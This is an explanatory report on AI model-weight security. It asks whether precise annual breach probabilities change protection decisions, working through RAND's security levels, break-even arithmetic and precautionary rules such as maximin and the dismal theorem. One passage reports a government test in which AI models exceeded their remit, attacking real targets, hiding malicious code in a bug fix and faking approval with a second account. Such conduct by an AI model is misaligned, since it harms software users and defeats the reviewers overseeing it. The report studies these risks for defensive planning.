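# Whether precise breach probabilities matter when losses could be catastrophic

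## What the decision is and which quantities enter it

Companies that build advanced AI models must decide how heavily to guard them against theft. Stronger protection costs more and slows the company's own work. Security planners often settle such trade-offs by estimating how likely a theft is and how much harm it would do. When the theft of a model could lead to a catastrophe, people disagree about whether the probability estimate is worth refining. One view holds that any plausible probability already justifies the strongest protection, so refining the estimate is largely wasted effort. Critics reply that protection costs money, that companies must choose among many security measures, and that boards and regulators ask for numbers.

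### Model weights and why theft is irreversible

The asset to guard is the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. The US policy research institute RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running a finished model then cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. A thief who copies the weights therefore avoids the much larger cost of training. The thief also needs the architecture, the structure the numbers fit into, but RAND considers that harder to keep secret than the weights and thinks an attacker might infer it from them.

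In this report, a breach means that someone has copied a model's weights without authorisation. Weights fill terabytes of storage, which makes such copying easier to notice than the loss of research know-how. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), some know-how can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Breaches also exclude distillation, in which a rival collects a model's answers and trains a different model to imitate it. US agencies accuse China-based companies of distilling American models, according to Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*.

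Nobody can undo the theft of a model's weights. A company can change a stolen password, and a bank can sometimes reverse a fraudulent transfer, but a thief can run stolen weights on any suitable hardware without the developer's permission. Copying also leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice. RAND observes that most intrusions by advanced attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them, and by then the thief may have passed the weights on. When RAND wrote, at least one of the most capable models of its day, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly. A stolen copy does become somewhat less important over time, as newer models overtake it and defenders adapt to its capabilities.

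### How a stolen model could cause a catastrophe

While a developer hosts a model, it can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, including cyber operations and biological misuse. The developer could do none of this if a thief ran the model on their own computers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could also remove the safeguards in the weights and redistribute the unrestricted model at scale.

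Some safeguards are not part of a model's weights. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security practitioner's reading of Anthropic's report. Fable 5 comes with broader classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests, while Mythos 5 is available only to invited organisations. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5 without any classifiers.

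Cyberattack is one route from there to large-scale harm. In KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, an Associated Press story, an unnamed US official describes a test in which the model found flaws in some of the government's most secure systems. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran one cyber challenge 122 times across several such models with their safeguards off and with internet access, according to ai.rud.is. In ten of the runs, a model took unapproved action against real targets. In the most serious case, the model tried to hide malicious code in a genuine bug fix for an open-source project and used a second account to fake approval for the change.

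A stolen model could also cause catastrophic losses by helping people build weapons. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Those safeguards protect the public only while the developer controls the model, so Anthropic lists weight security among its measures against chemical and biological weapons. A state that stole a model might cause harm more slowly. *AI Security Priorities* expects that such a theft could erase years of technological advantage and worsen a race between countries.

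These are reasons to think a catastrophe is possible, but they don't establish how likely one is after a theft. The thief may be a government that keeps the model to itself or a criminal group that uses it for fraud. RAND cites an estimate of more than $10 billion for the damage from NotPetya, destructive malware that spread through many organisations. A $20 trillion catastrophe, the figure used in the example below, would be about two thousand times as large.

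### RAND's five security levels

Discussions of weight protection mostly use a scale from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each by the attacker that a system at that level should be able to stop. The sizes below are rough upper limits for a single operation.

| Level | Attacker | Size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 |
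| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | 100 people from several professions, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion |

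Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND writes that a system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most operations of the kind that level is meant to stop, and that one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 operations a year of the SL4 kind, but only a handful of the SL5 kind. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that security reviews have put both companies at or just below SL3, though Anthropic disputes the assessments.

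In this report, "maximal protection" means security intended to stop the most capable states, roughly SL5, regardless of expense or delay. RAND outlined that level, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, is a first attempt to turn the outline into detailed requirements.

RAND's report estimates the chance that a given class of attacker would succeed with a given method, which a reader could easily mistake for the chance that a developer loses its weights. RAND listed 38 methods of attack and, after consulting experts, scored how feasible each is for five classes of attacker. The scores run from 1 to 5 in bands of 20 percentage points, so a 1 means a chance of success of up to 20% and a 5 means more than 80%. Finding and exploiting a software flaw unknown to the vendor scores 1 for amateurs, 4 for crime syndicates and 5 for both classes of state operation. Bribing an employee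 scores 1 for amateurs and 5 for the most capable states.

These scores differ from an annual breach probability in at least two ways. RAND scored attacks against an average technology company at SL1, which is much easier to attack than a developer near SL3. It also counted an attack as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even when further steps remained. If a theft takes three steps and each has a 70% chance of success, the whole attempt succeeds only about 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

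The scores describe a single operation, however, and RAND warns that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of tries. If each of n attempts has an independent chance s of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, so ten attempts at 5% each give about 40%. Turning RAND's scores into a yearly figure would therefore require knowing how many attackers will try, how many steps they need and how well the developer's actual defences work, none of which is in the scores.

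RAND instead used the scores to place each security measure at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on the attack in question, so the scale doesn't require an annual probability. Anthropic's security standard similarly names the groups of attackers it covers, such as criminal hackers and corporate spies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults the company for not setting a quantitative threshold that its protection must meet.

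### Probability, expected loss and precision

The breach probability, p, is the chance that an attacker steals a model's weights within one year under a stated level of protection. The definition specifies the period and the level of protection because the probability for the same model depends on both. For example, a steady 10% a year compounds to about 41% over five years.

The expected loss is p times H, the average harm if the breach happens. If p is 5% and H is $100 billion, the expected loss is $5 billion a year. In most years the actual loss would be zero, and in a year with a breach it would average $100 billion. Averaging over these outcomes is useful for comparing a rare disaster with a cost that is certain.

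Precision is how narrow an estimate is, and accuracy is how close it comes to the truth. If the true value of p is 20%, an estimate of 4% to 5% is precise but badly wrong. An estimate of 2% to 30% would be imprecise but would contain the true value. A narrow range can therefore do harm if it persuades people to stop worrying about values outside it.

A developer that knew p exactly would still not know whether a theft will happen this year. It would have the most accurate probability possible given everything anyone could learn about the attackers and the defences, just as a casino knows the odds of a roulette wheel without knowing the next number.

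The value of a security measure depends on how much it reduces p, which can't be worked out from p alone. Suppose two developers both face a 10% chance of theft, one almost entirely from outside hackers and the other almost entirely from its own staff. Tighter network defences might remove most of the first developer's risk but almost none of the second's. RAND similarly notes that extra spending against one of its categories of attack does not make up for a gap in another. The decision therefore requires estimates of both the starting probability and the share of it that a measure removes, and a good estimate of one does not guarantee a good estimate of the other.

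### The running example

The following case is invented. Its numbers are round to keep the arithmetic simple, and they are not estimates for a real company.

A developer holds the weights of a dangerous model. It believes that, with its present defences, the annual breach probability p is between 2% and 30%. Its advisers see a 1% chance that a theft would lead to a catastrophe costing $20 trillion, so the expected harm to society from a theft is $200 billion. The expected loss is therefore $4 billion a year if p is 2%, and $60 billion a year if p is 30%.

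The developer can keep its present defences or buy one of two packages. Package A costs $1 billion a year and halves p. Package B, maximal protection, costs $10 billion a year, including the cost of delay to the developer's work, and cuts p by 90%.

| Choice | Yearly cost | p if it is now 2% | p if it is now 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present defences | none added | 2% | 30% |
| Package A | $1 billion | 1% | 15% |
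| Package B | $10 billion | 0.2% | 3% |

Package B removes 1.8 percentage points of risk at the low end of the range and 27 points at the high end, for the same price. If a package costs c and removes a share r of the breach probability, the yearly total of spending and expected loss is

c + (1 − r) × p × H

For the present defences, c and r are both zero.

The example treats H as known, although the 1% inside it is as much a guess as p, and a tenfold error in either would matter equally. It also gives H the same value for every thief, whereas a real package might stop criminals but not states. Holding these things fixed isolates the value of knowing p. Most of the $200 billion would be an external loss, meaning harm to people other than the developer, while the developer pays for the package. The sum above counts both the external loss and the cost of the package, as a decision-maker acting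 for society would.

The question is which choices, if any, would change if p were known exactly. One answer is that none would, because a large enough loss makes strong protection worth its price anywhere in the plausible range. A more radical answer is that under deep uncertainty, when decision-makers do not know or cannot agree on the probabilities, they should guard against catastrophe without using p at all. Others reply that Package B costs $9 billion a year more than Package A, and that whether the extra protection is worth that much depends on p. Some need estimates to divide a security budget among individual controls, such as requiring two people to approve access to the weights, because they have to judge which control lowers p the most. Another answer is that boards and regulators need a figure to approve spending and hold developers to a standard, even where the figure would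 not change the developer's own choice.

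## The case that a better estimate would not change the decision

If a developer would buy the same protection at every plausible breach probability, it gains nothing from a more precise estimate. The argument that developers are in this position has four steps:

1. The average harm from a theft, H, is enormous.
2. With so large an H, the expected loss exceeds the cost of protection even at the lowest plausible breach probability.
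3. At any higher probability, protection is worth still more.
4. So no refinement of the estimate within the plausible range would change the choice.

In step 2, the developer should compare the cost of protection with the part of the expected loss it removes, because protection rarely removes the whole loss. In the running example, the expected loss at p = 2% is $4 billion a year. A package that cost $3 billion and halved p would remove only $2 billion of expected loss, so it would be a bad purchase even though it cost less than the full $4 billion.

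### The break-even probability

A package that costs c a year and removes a share r of the breach probability lowers the expected loss by r × p × H. It pays for itself when

r × p × H > c

Dividing both sides by r × H gives the break-even probability, p*, at which the benefit equals the cost:

p* = c / (r × H)

For Package A, p* is $1 billion / (0.5 × $200 billion), or 1%. That is below the developer's range of 2% to 30%, so A pays for itself at every probability in that range. The table shows yearly spending plus expected loss at three values of p.

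| | p = 2% | p = 10% | p = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present defences | $4 billion | $20 billion | $60 billion |
| Package A | $3 billion | $11 billion | $31 billion |
| Net saving from A | $1 billion | $9 billion | $29 billion |

If one adviser puts p at 3% and another puts it at 25%, their estimates differ by a factor of about eight, but both should vote for A. They would need a better estimate only if one of them thought p might be below 1%.

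Even then, one possible mistake is much larger than the other. If p were 0.2%, A would cost $1 billion a year and remove $0.2 billion of expected loss, wasting $0.8 billion a year. If p were 30% and the developer did nothing, it would miss out on a net saving of $29 billion a year.

### Why learning p can be worth nothing

The value of information is how much a decision's result improves, on average, when the decision-maker learns an uncertain quantity before choosing. Ronald Howard, an American decision analyst, set out the idea in "Information Value Theory" (1966), using the example of a company bidding for a contract without knowing its own costs or its rivals' lowest bid. With Howard's figures, learning the rivals' lowest bid was worth 27 times as much as learning the costs. A company that knows the rivals' lowest bid can go just below it, whereas knowing its own costs would only lead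 it to adjust its bid a little.

Suppose the developer thinks the three values of p in the table are equally likely. If it has to choose now, its best choice is A, with an average total of $15 billion a year. If it could learn the true value of p first, it would still choose A whether that value was 2%, 10% or 30%. The totals would be $3 billion, $11 billion and $31 billion respectively, which also average $15 billion. The value of learning p is the difference between the two averages, which is zero.

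The result would be the same however we weighted the values between 2% and 30%, since A is the better choice at every value in that range. A study that only narrowed the range, say to between 5% and 12%, would also be worth nothing, because partial information can't be worth more than the exact answer.

This calculation assumes that the developer cares only about averages. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes other measures for people who dislike risk, such as the most they would pay for the information. The choice of measure makes no difference here, because a developer that especially feared large losses would have even more reason to choose A and would also pay nothing to learn p.

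The zero value of learning p depends on the bottom of the range. Suppose the developer admits a one-in-ten chance that p is 0.2%. Learning p would then save it $0.8 billion in one case out of ten, or $80 million a year on average. That would pay for a good deal of research, but it is only 8% of A's yearly cost. A developer with such doubts could also buy A first and commission the research afterwards.

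Waiting for the research before buying would usually be a mistake. A six-month delay forgoes half of the yearly net saving from A, which is $0.5 billion at p = 2% and $14.5 billion at p = 30%. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which waiting for conclusive data about AI risks can leave society exposed, but acting too early can entrench measures that don't work. The example leaves out the second danger by assuming that A halves p.

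### Extending the argument to maximal protection

So far the argument supports only a fairly cheap package. For a loss of $200 billion, the choice between A and B depends on p, and critics of the argument start from that fact. The choice no longer depends on p when the loss is much larger.

Suppose H is $20 trillion. That would be the figure if every theft led to the catastrophe in the example, or if one theft in ten led to a catastrophe costing $200 trillion. Package B costs $9 billion a year more than A and removes 90% of p where A removes 50%. The extra 40 percentage points are worth the extra cost when

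0.4 × p × $20 trillion > $9 billion

B has the lowest yearly total of spending and expected loss whenever p is above about 0.11%, far below the 2% at the bottom of the developer's range. At p = 2%, the total would be $400 billion with present defences, $201 billion with A and $50 billion with B. Learning p exactly would again be worth nothing, but this time the developer would buy B, the maximal protection.

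B beats A across the whole range once H reaches $9 billion / (0.4 × 2%) = $1.125 trillion, which is far less than $20 trillion. In the running example, H would reach that level if the chance that a theft leads to the $20 trillion catastrophe were about 5.6%, rather than the advisers' 1%.

Someone who uses the argument to defend B therefore relies heavily on their estimate of H. The difference between 1% and 5.6% is small for a guess about an event with no close precedent, but it determines whether p matters to the choice. A developer in this position might learn more from studying what a thief could do with its model than how likely the theft is.

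### Break-even analysis in US homeland security

US agencies use the same arithmetic for attacks whose probability they cannot estimate. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells agencies how to weigh the costs and benefits of regulations in Circular A-4. When an agency can't put a money value on most of a rule's benefits, OMB recommends that it calculate how small those benefits could be and still cover the costs. The current version dates from 2003. The government replaced it in 2023 but restored it in early 2025.

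OMB presents break-even analysis as one aid among several, but the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that it should be the deciding test in nearly all cases where uncertainty prevents a full comparison of costs and benefits. Security rules are an obvious candidate for this test. According to *The Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security Focused Regulations*, they have largely escaped the analysis applied to other major federal rules, partly because people understand the probabilities and consequences so poorly.

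The US Transportation Security Administration used the method in a proposed cybersecurity rule for railways, public transport and pipelines. TSA (2024) put the rule's cost to freight rail at $98.22 million a year. It cited a trade association's estimate that a nationwide freight shutdown would cost more than $2 billion a day, so a shutdown of about five days would cost $10 billion. Dividing the yearly cost by that loss gives 0.0098, so the rule would pay for itself if it prevented one such shutdown every 102 years. If many railways already take some of the required measures, the yearly cost falls to $65.95 million and the interval rises to 152 years. TSA concluded that the benefits were likely to justify the costs, partly because of the risk of a catastrophic incident.

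The same calculation for the developer gives one averted theft every 200 years for Package A if H is $200 billion, and one every 2,000 years for Package B if H is $20 trillion. These figures make protection look like an easy choice.

A break-even figure is how often a rule must prevent an attack to justify its cost. It can mislead, because a rule can't prevent more attacks than would otherwise happen. If an attack would occur only once in 1,000 years, no rule could prevent one every century. Someone who finds a break-even figure of "one every 102 years" reassuring has already judged that attacks would happen more often than that without the rule, and that the rule would stop enough of them. That judgement can be rough, but it still involves a probability.

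LaTourrette and Willis (2007) made more of that judgement explicit in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*. They examined a plan to require passports or similar documents from people entering the United States by land from nearby countries. The border agency's preferred version cost about $360 million a year. LaTourrette and Willis estimated the expected loss from terrorism with a model built for insurers, which combines experts' views of terrorists' intentions and capabilities with estimates of the damage from attacks on several thousand targets. The result was $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year, depending on the values assigned to deaths and injuries.

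They then divided the cost by the expected loss to find what they call the critical risk reduction, the share of the loss that the rule would have to remove. It was 7% to 13%. The range widened to 3.5% to 35% when they also tried halving and doubling the model's risk level and using a lower valuation of casualties.

This result is much less clear-cut than the one for Package A. A reader could believe that document checks would remove 4% of all US terrorism losses and still doubt that they would remove 30%. Uncertainty about the attacks therefore mattered to the decision, even though the possible losses included nuclear explosions. LaTourrette and Willis also considered a nuclear explosion on its own, with an average loss of $42 billion. At a slightly higher cost estimate, the rule would have to prevent one every 100 years to break even. They warn that this framing leaves out how likely the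 explosion is in the first place, and that a break-even figure is what a rule must achieve, which may differ from what it will achieve.

The U.S. Coast Guard's *Cybersecurity in the Marine Transportation System* (2025) is a final rule for ships and ports that costs about $138.7 million a year. The Coast Guard adopted it despite writing that it could not quantify how many attacks would occur without the rule, how much harm they would do or how many the rule would prevent.

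The Coast Guard then had to decide how often companies must hire experts to try to break into their systems. The final rule requires these tests every five years. Requiring them every year would have raised the rule's total cost by $43.5 million a year, to $182.2 million, and the Coast Guard rejected that option as prohibitively expensive. By TSA's method, the extra cost would pay for itself if annual tests averted one additional $10 billion incident every 230 years. If a low threshold like this is enough to justify the rule, it should also be enough to justify annual tests. The Coast Guard's refusal suggests that it doubted the extra tests would prevent much, or that it gave the certain cost more weight than this calculation does.

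### Whether the protection works

The result depends on both p and r, and the argument eliminates only the need to know p. If H is $20 trillion and p is 2%, the expected loss is $400 billion a year, and B's additional cost of $9 billion is 2.25% of that. B is therefore the better choice only if it removes at least 2.25 percentage points more of the original breach probability than A does. If A removes 50%, B must remove at least 52.25%. If p is 30%, an advantage of 0.15 percentage points is enough.

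The example assumes an advantage of 40 points, which is well above either threshold. But the true advantage could be close to zero if A already stopped every criminal group and neither package stopped a determined state. In that case the developer would waste $9 billion a year by choosing B, whatever the value of p.

Suppose the developer thinks B is equally likely to work as promised or to add nothing to A. At p = 2%, B's average benefit over A is then half of $160 billion, or $80 billion, so the developer should still buy B if it has to choose now. A reliable test of B would save the developer $9 billion if B adds nothing, which makes the test worth up to $4.5 billion a year. Learning p would still be worth nothing, because B is still the better choice at both ends of the range. The developer should therefore spend its research money on finding out whether B works.

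Protecting one kind of target may also lead attackers to choose a less protected one, which transfers some of the risk without reducing it, as LaTourrette and Willis point out about terrorism. A state that failed to steal one developer's weights might steal a similar model from a competitor. If half of the thieves Package A stopped went on to do equal harm with a competitor's model, A would remove only a quarter of the expected loss to society. For a $200 billion loss, its break-even probability would double from 1% to 2%, the bottom of the developer's range.

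### How much harm a theft adds

The argument also assumes that the harm from a theft, H, is enormous. H should include only the harm that the theft adds to what would have happened anyway. If a thief could soon get a similar model by legal or cheaper means, the theft adds less harm.

One substitute is an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Suppose a stolen model would be useful to a thief for two years, with the harm spread evenly over that time, and an equally capable open-weight model appeared after six months. The theft would then add only the first six months of harm, a quarter of the total. H would fall from $200 billion to $50 billion, and the break-even probability for A would rise from 1% to 4%. That is within the developer's range for p, so knowing p would have some value.

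The table shows how the break-even probabilities change as substitutes take over more of the harm.

| Share of the harm that the theft adds | A beats present defences if p is above (full harm $200 billion) | B beats A if p is above (full harm $20 trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 2% | 0.23% |
| 25% | 4% | 0.45% |
| 10% | 10% | 1.1% |

If the full harm is $200 billion, the argument begins to fail once substitutes account for more than half of that harm, but if the full harm is $20 trillion, the argument holds even when substitutes account for 90%.

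Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, is a second substitute, and the evidence for it grew during 2026. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that rivals send millions of questions to collect those answers. In February, Anthropic said three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that OpenAI and Google disclosed similar campaigns against their models. In September, three US security agencies named six Chinese companies. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the targets and says the copying could give rivals valuable reasoning and coding abilities without the full cost of developing them.

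If these accounts are right, a rival can get much of a model's ability without access to its weights. In written testimony to a US House committee in April, Yusuf Mahmood described the results as near-frontier models, meaning close to the best available. Most of the evidence comes from American companies and officials, who have commercial or political reasons to stress the scale of the copying. They have less reason to exaggerate how well the copies work, and the White House was more cautious on that point: its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that the copies do not match the full capabilities of the American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

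Defenders of the argument reply, correctly, that stolen weights come without the developer's safeguards, but a criminal can get an unrestricted model in other ways. Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safety guardrails, Fox News reports, and people who download an open-weight model can retrain it to answer requests it used to refuse.

A better reply is that distillation copies only what the developer lets outsiders see. A rival training on the answers of Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, would collect few examples of the abilities its classifiers are meant to block, whereas a thief with the weights would have all of those abilities. Outsiders also can't distil a model they can't query, so theft may be their only way to get a developer's strongest models while those are being trained and tested before release.

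Even a short lead could account for much of the harm. A model that finds software flaws is most dangerous before defenders have used similar models to find and repair those flaws. If half of the harm in the earlier example occurred in the first six months, the theft would add $100 billion in harm, rather than the $50 billion that assumed an even spread, and the break-even probability for A would be 2%.

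The argument is therefore strongest for a new model that outsiders cannot yet use. After a year of public access, rivals may have distilled much of what the model can do, and open-weight developers may have caught up with it. If a theft then added only a tenth of the original $200 billion, Package A would be worth its price only if p were above 10%, and the developer would have good reason to find out whether it was.

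## The case for guarding against catastrophe without a probability

The previous argument still depends on the breach probability, p. It shows that Package A is better than the present defences for any p between 2% and 30%, but someone who put p at 0.2% could use the same arithmetic to reject it. Supporters of a more radical view think the choice should not depend on p at all. They doubt that anyone has good grounds for setting the bottom of the range at 2% rather than 0.2%, and they think a calculation built on such figures hides how little anyone knows.

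Some economists make the same complaint about forecasts of climate damage. Joseph Stiglitz and Nicholas Stern told The Intercept that extreme climate events could occur and that nobody should act as if their probabilities were known. If the probability of weight theft is also unknown, the developer needs a way to choose without it.

### Maximin and Gardiner's conditions

Under the maximin rule, a decision-maker chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In a well-known objection by the economist John Harsanyi, someone with a dull, badly paid job in New York is offered a much better one in Chicago, but would have to fly there. The worst outcome of accepting is death in a plane crash, so under maximin the person should stay in New York.

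The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006), defends maximin only for special circumstances. He took three conditions from John Rawls, who had used the rule in his theory of justice, and added the fourth:

1. The decision-makers have no reliable information about the probabilities.
2. They care little about anything they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
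3. The other options have outcomes that they could not accept.
4. The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

Harsanyi's traveller meets neither of the first two conditions, because people know that planes rarely crash and a better job matters a great deal.

Weight theft only partly meets the condition about probabilities. The developer has some evidence about theft, such as RAND's scores for methods of attack and past intrusions at other companies. It has much less evidence for the 1% chance that a theft leads to a catastrophe, because nobody has a record of what thieves do with dangerous models. Gardiner's rule therefore suits the uncertainty about harm better than the uncertainty about theft.

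The threat also has to be realistic. According to the philosopher Jeroen Hopster, scholars who disagree about almost everything else in precaution agree on this. Theft of model weights is clearly realistic, because capable attackers exist and models have leaked before. It is harder to judge whether a catastrophe would realistically follow. Developers have added safeguards because their tests could not rule out that their models would give serious help with biological weapons, but that is weaker evidence than a demonstration that the models can give such help.

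Most people would call a $20 trillion disaster unacceptable, so the condition about gains is the main difficulty. A government might consider Package B's $10 billion a year minor compared with such a loss. But a company might not survive the expense, and patients would also lose if the delay held back a useful medical discovery.

Gardiner's conditions also assume that the cautious option guarantees a tolerable minimum, which none of the choices in the running example does.

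| Choice | Worst outcome in a year |
|---|---|
| Present defences | $20 trillion |
| Package A | $20 trillion, plus $1 billion for the package |
| Package B | $20 trillion, plus $10 billion for the package |

Package B makes a theft less likely but still possible. Taken literally, maximin therefore favours the present defences over B, because the worst outcome is the same catastrophe with either and B costs more. The rule would favour B only if B could stop every attacker. It favours an option that removes the danger altogether, such as not building the model, over any defences that could fail.

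Other cautious rules avoid this result. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025) lists several, including Γ-maximin (gamma-maximin). A developer using it would calculate each option's average yearly total at the least favourable probability in its range, and choose the option with the lowest. At p = 30%, the totals are $60 billion with present defences, $31 billion with A and $16 billion with B, so the developer buys B.

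The developer has to defend 30% as the top of the range, though it doesn't have to judge which values between 2% and 30% are more likely. If the range ended at 10%, the totals would be $20 billion, $11 billion and $12 billion, and the developer would buy A. The argument would therefore be about the highest value p could reasonably take rather than the right estimate of p.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for focusing on the worst case. Ambiguity aversion means assuming unfavourable probabilities when nobody can assign exact ones. Risk avoidance means giving bad outcomes extra weight even when the probabilities are known. The difference matters for research spending. If a study lowered the top of the range from 30% to 10%, a developer following Γ-maximin out of ambiguity aversion would switch from B to A and save $9 billion a year. A developer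 who gives catastrophes extra weight might buy B anyway.

### The ruin argument

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, base their case for precaution on repeated exposure to risk. A small risk of ruin may look acceptable each time, but a society that keeps taking it will almost certainly be ruined. If a practice carries a 1% chance each year of destroying civilisation, the chance of ruin is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, within 100 years and more than 99% within 500 years.

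In "The Precautionary Principle" (2014), Nassim Taleb and his coauthors use "ruin" for a loss from which recovery is impossible, as when a gambler has no money left to bet. They measure harm by adding up the destruction over all the time it lasts, so permanent destruction counts as infinite. Any probability of infinite harm above zero then gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh. They conclude that cost-benefit analysis is useless for such risks and that people must avoid the actions that create them. They limit this conclusion to irreversible harm that spreads through a whole system, and accept ordinary risk management for other harms.

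Ruin becomes nearly certain over time only if the yearly risk doesn't shrink too quickly. If the risk started at 1% a year and halved every year, the total chance of ruin would never exceed 2%. The probability also determines how soon ruin becomes likely. At a steady 1% a year, the chance of ruin reaches one half after 69 years, while at 0.01% it takes about 6,900 years, which leaves far more time to find a remedy. Taleb and colleagues ignore this difference when they recommend treating any genuine risk of ruin as if it were inevitable.

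The theft of one model is not ruin in the sense Taleb and colleagues use. Nobody can recall the stolen copies, but people may still recover from the harm those copies do. A loss of $20 trillion is less than a fifth of what the world produces in a year. At least one leading model had already leaked when RAND wrote its report, which shows that a theft can happen without causing ruin. It does not show that the risk of ruin is absent. Taleb and colleagues rightly reject past survival as proof of that, because nobody would be left to record a case of ruin.

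Someone might still use a stolen model to design a disease that spreads around the world, which is the kind of self-propagating harm the argument is about. How often a theft would lead to that is again a question of probability. Taleb and colleagues hope to avoid that question by asking only whether a harm could become global, but people can disagree about that as well. Taleb and colleagues class genetically modified crops as a ruinous risk, while they call the harm from nuclear energy comparatively limited. Someone who classified the two the other way round could use the same mathematics to restrict reactors and permit the crops.

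Even if the catastrophe in the running example were ruin, the argument would not support Package B. The table gives the chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 years, assuming that p stays constant and 1% of thefts lead to a catastrophe.

| Choice | If p is now 2% | If p is now 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Present defences | 2.0% | 26% |
| Package A | 1.0% | 14% |
| Package B | 0.2% | 3.0% |

Every figure would approach 100% if the period were long enough. A developer that followed the argument strictly would refuse to build the model. A developer that buys B because 3% is much lower than 26% is comparing probabilities.

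### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Taleb and colleagues reach an infinite loss by assuming that ruin lasts forever. The economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar result by considering what people do not know. His 2009 paper, *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, uses climate change as its example and makes the argument in three steps.

The argument begins with planners who are unsure of an important quantity, such as how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles. Their data are too limited to rule out extreme values, so their forecast must allow for them. This gives the forecast a "fat tail", meaning that the probability of an outcome falls slowly as the outcome gets worse. Weitzman stresses that the tail stays fat even after the planners have learned all they can from the data.

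The next step concerns how people value losses. In many economic models, an extra dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one, and its value rises without limit as people approach complete destitution. The last step is to multiply each possible loss by its probability and add up the results:

expected loss = q₁L₁ + q₂L₂ + q₃L₃ + …

Here L₁, L₂, … are increasingly severe losses and q₁, q₂, … are their probabilities. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a $1 trillion loss, which adds $10 billion to the sum, and each further loss is ten times as large as the one before. If each is also 100 times less likely than the one before, the terms are $10 billion, $1 billion, $0.1 billion and so on, and the total never exceeds about $11.1 billion. If each is only ten times less likely, every term adds another $10 billion and the total grows without limit, so the expected loss has no finite value.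 Economists call this result the dismal theorem.

The dollars in this example represent lost welfare. The world can't lose more money than it has, but in Weitzman's model there is no limit to how bad it is to lose nearly everything.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, accepted the mathematics but disputed how often it applies. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), he writes that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the structure of uncertainty and on people's preferences. The tail has to be fat enough, and the welfare loss has to grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. Anyone with such preferences would give up almost everything to avoid a tiny chance of destitution. If extinction counts as an enormous but finite loss, the expected loss is no longer infinite. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), he had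 credited Weitzman with an important point about how analysts choose probability distributions.

Weitzman (2011) replied that he was much more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details. The conclusion depends on whether probabilities fall faster than damages rise, and an analyst who leaves out the most extreme outcomes assumes that they do. The philosopher Corey Dethier thinks the two economists disagree less about evidence or theory than about which possibilities people should consider when making political decisions.

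For a developer, the fat tail would have to be in H, the harm from a theft, because p cannot exceed 100%. But if H were infinite, the expected loss would be infinite with present defences, with A and with B, since even 0.2% of an infinite loss is infinite. The developer could rank these options only by putting some limit on H, and then both p and the cost of protection would matter again.

More modestly, an average can be far too low if it leaves out the worst cases. Suppose the developer's advisers had overlooked a one-in-10,000 chance that a theft leads to human extinction, and that society valued this loss at $2,000 trillion. Including it would double H by adding $200 billion, and would lower the break-even probability for Package A from 1% to 0.5%. A developer that takes Weitzman seriously would therefore investigate the worst uses of its model but still have a reason to estimate p.

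### When every option could end in catastrophe

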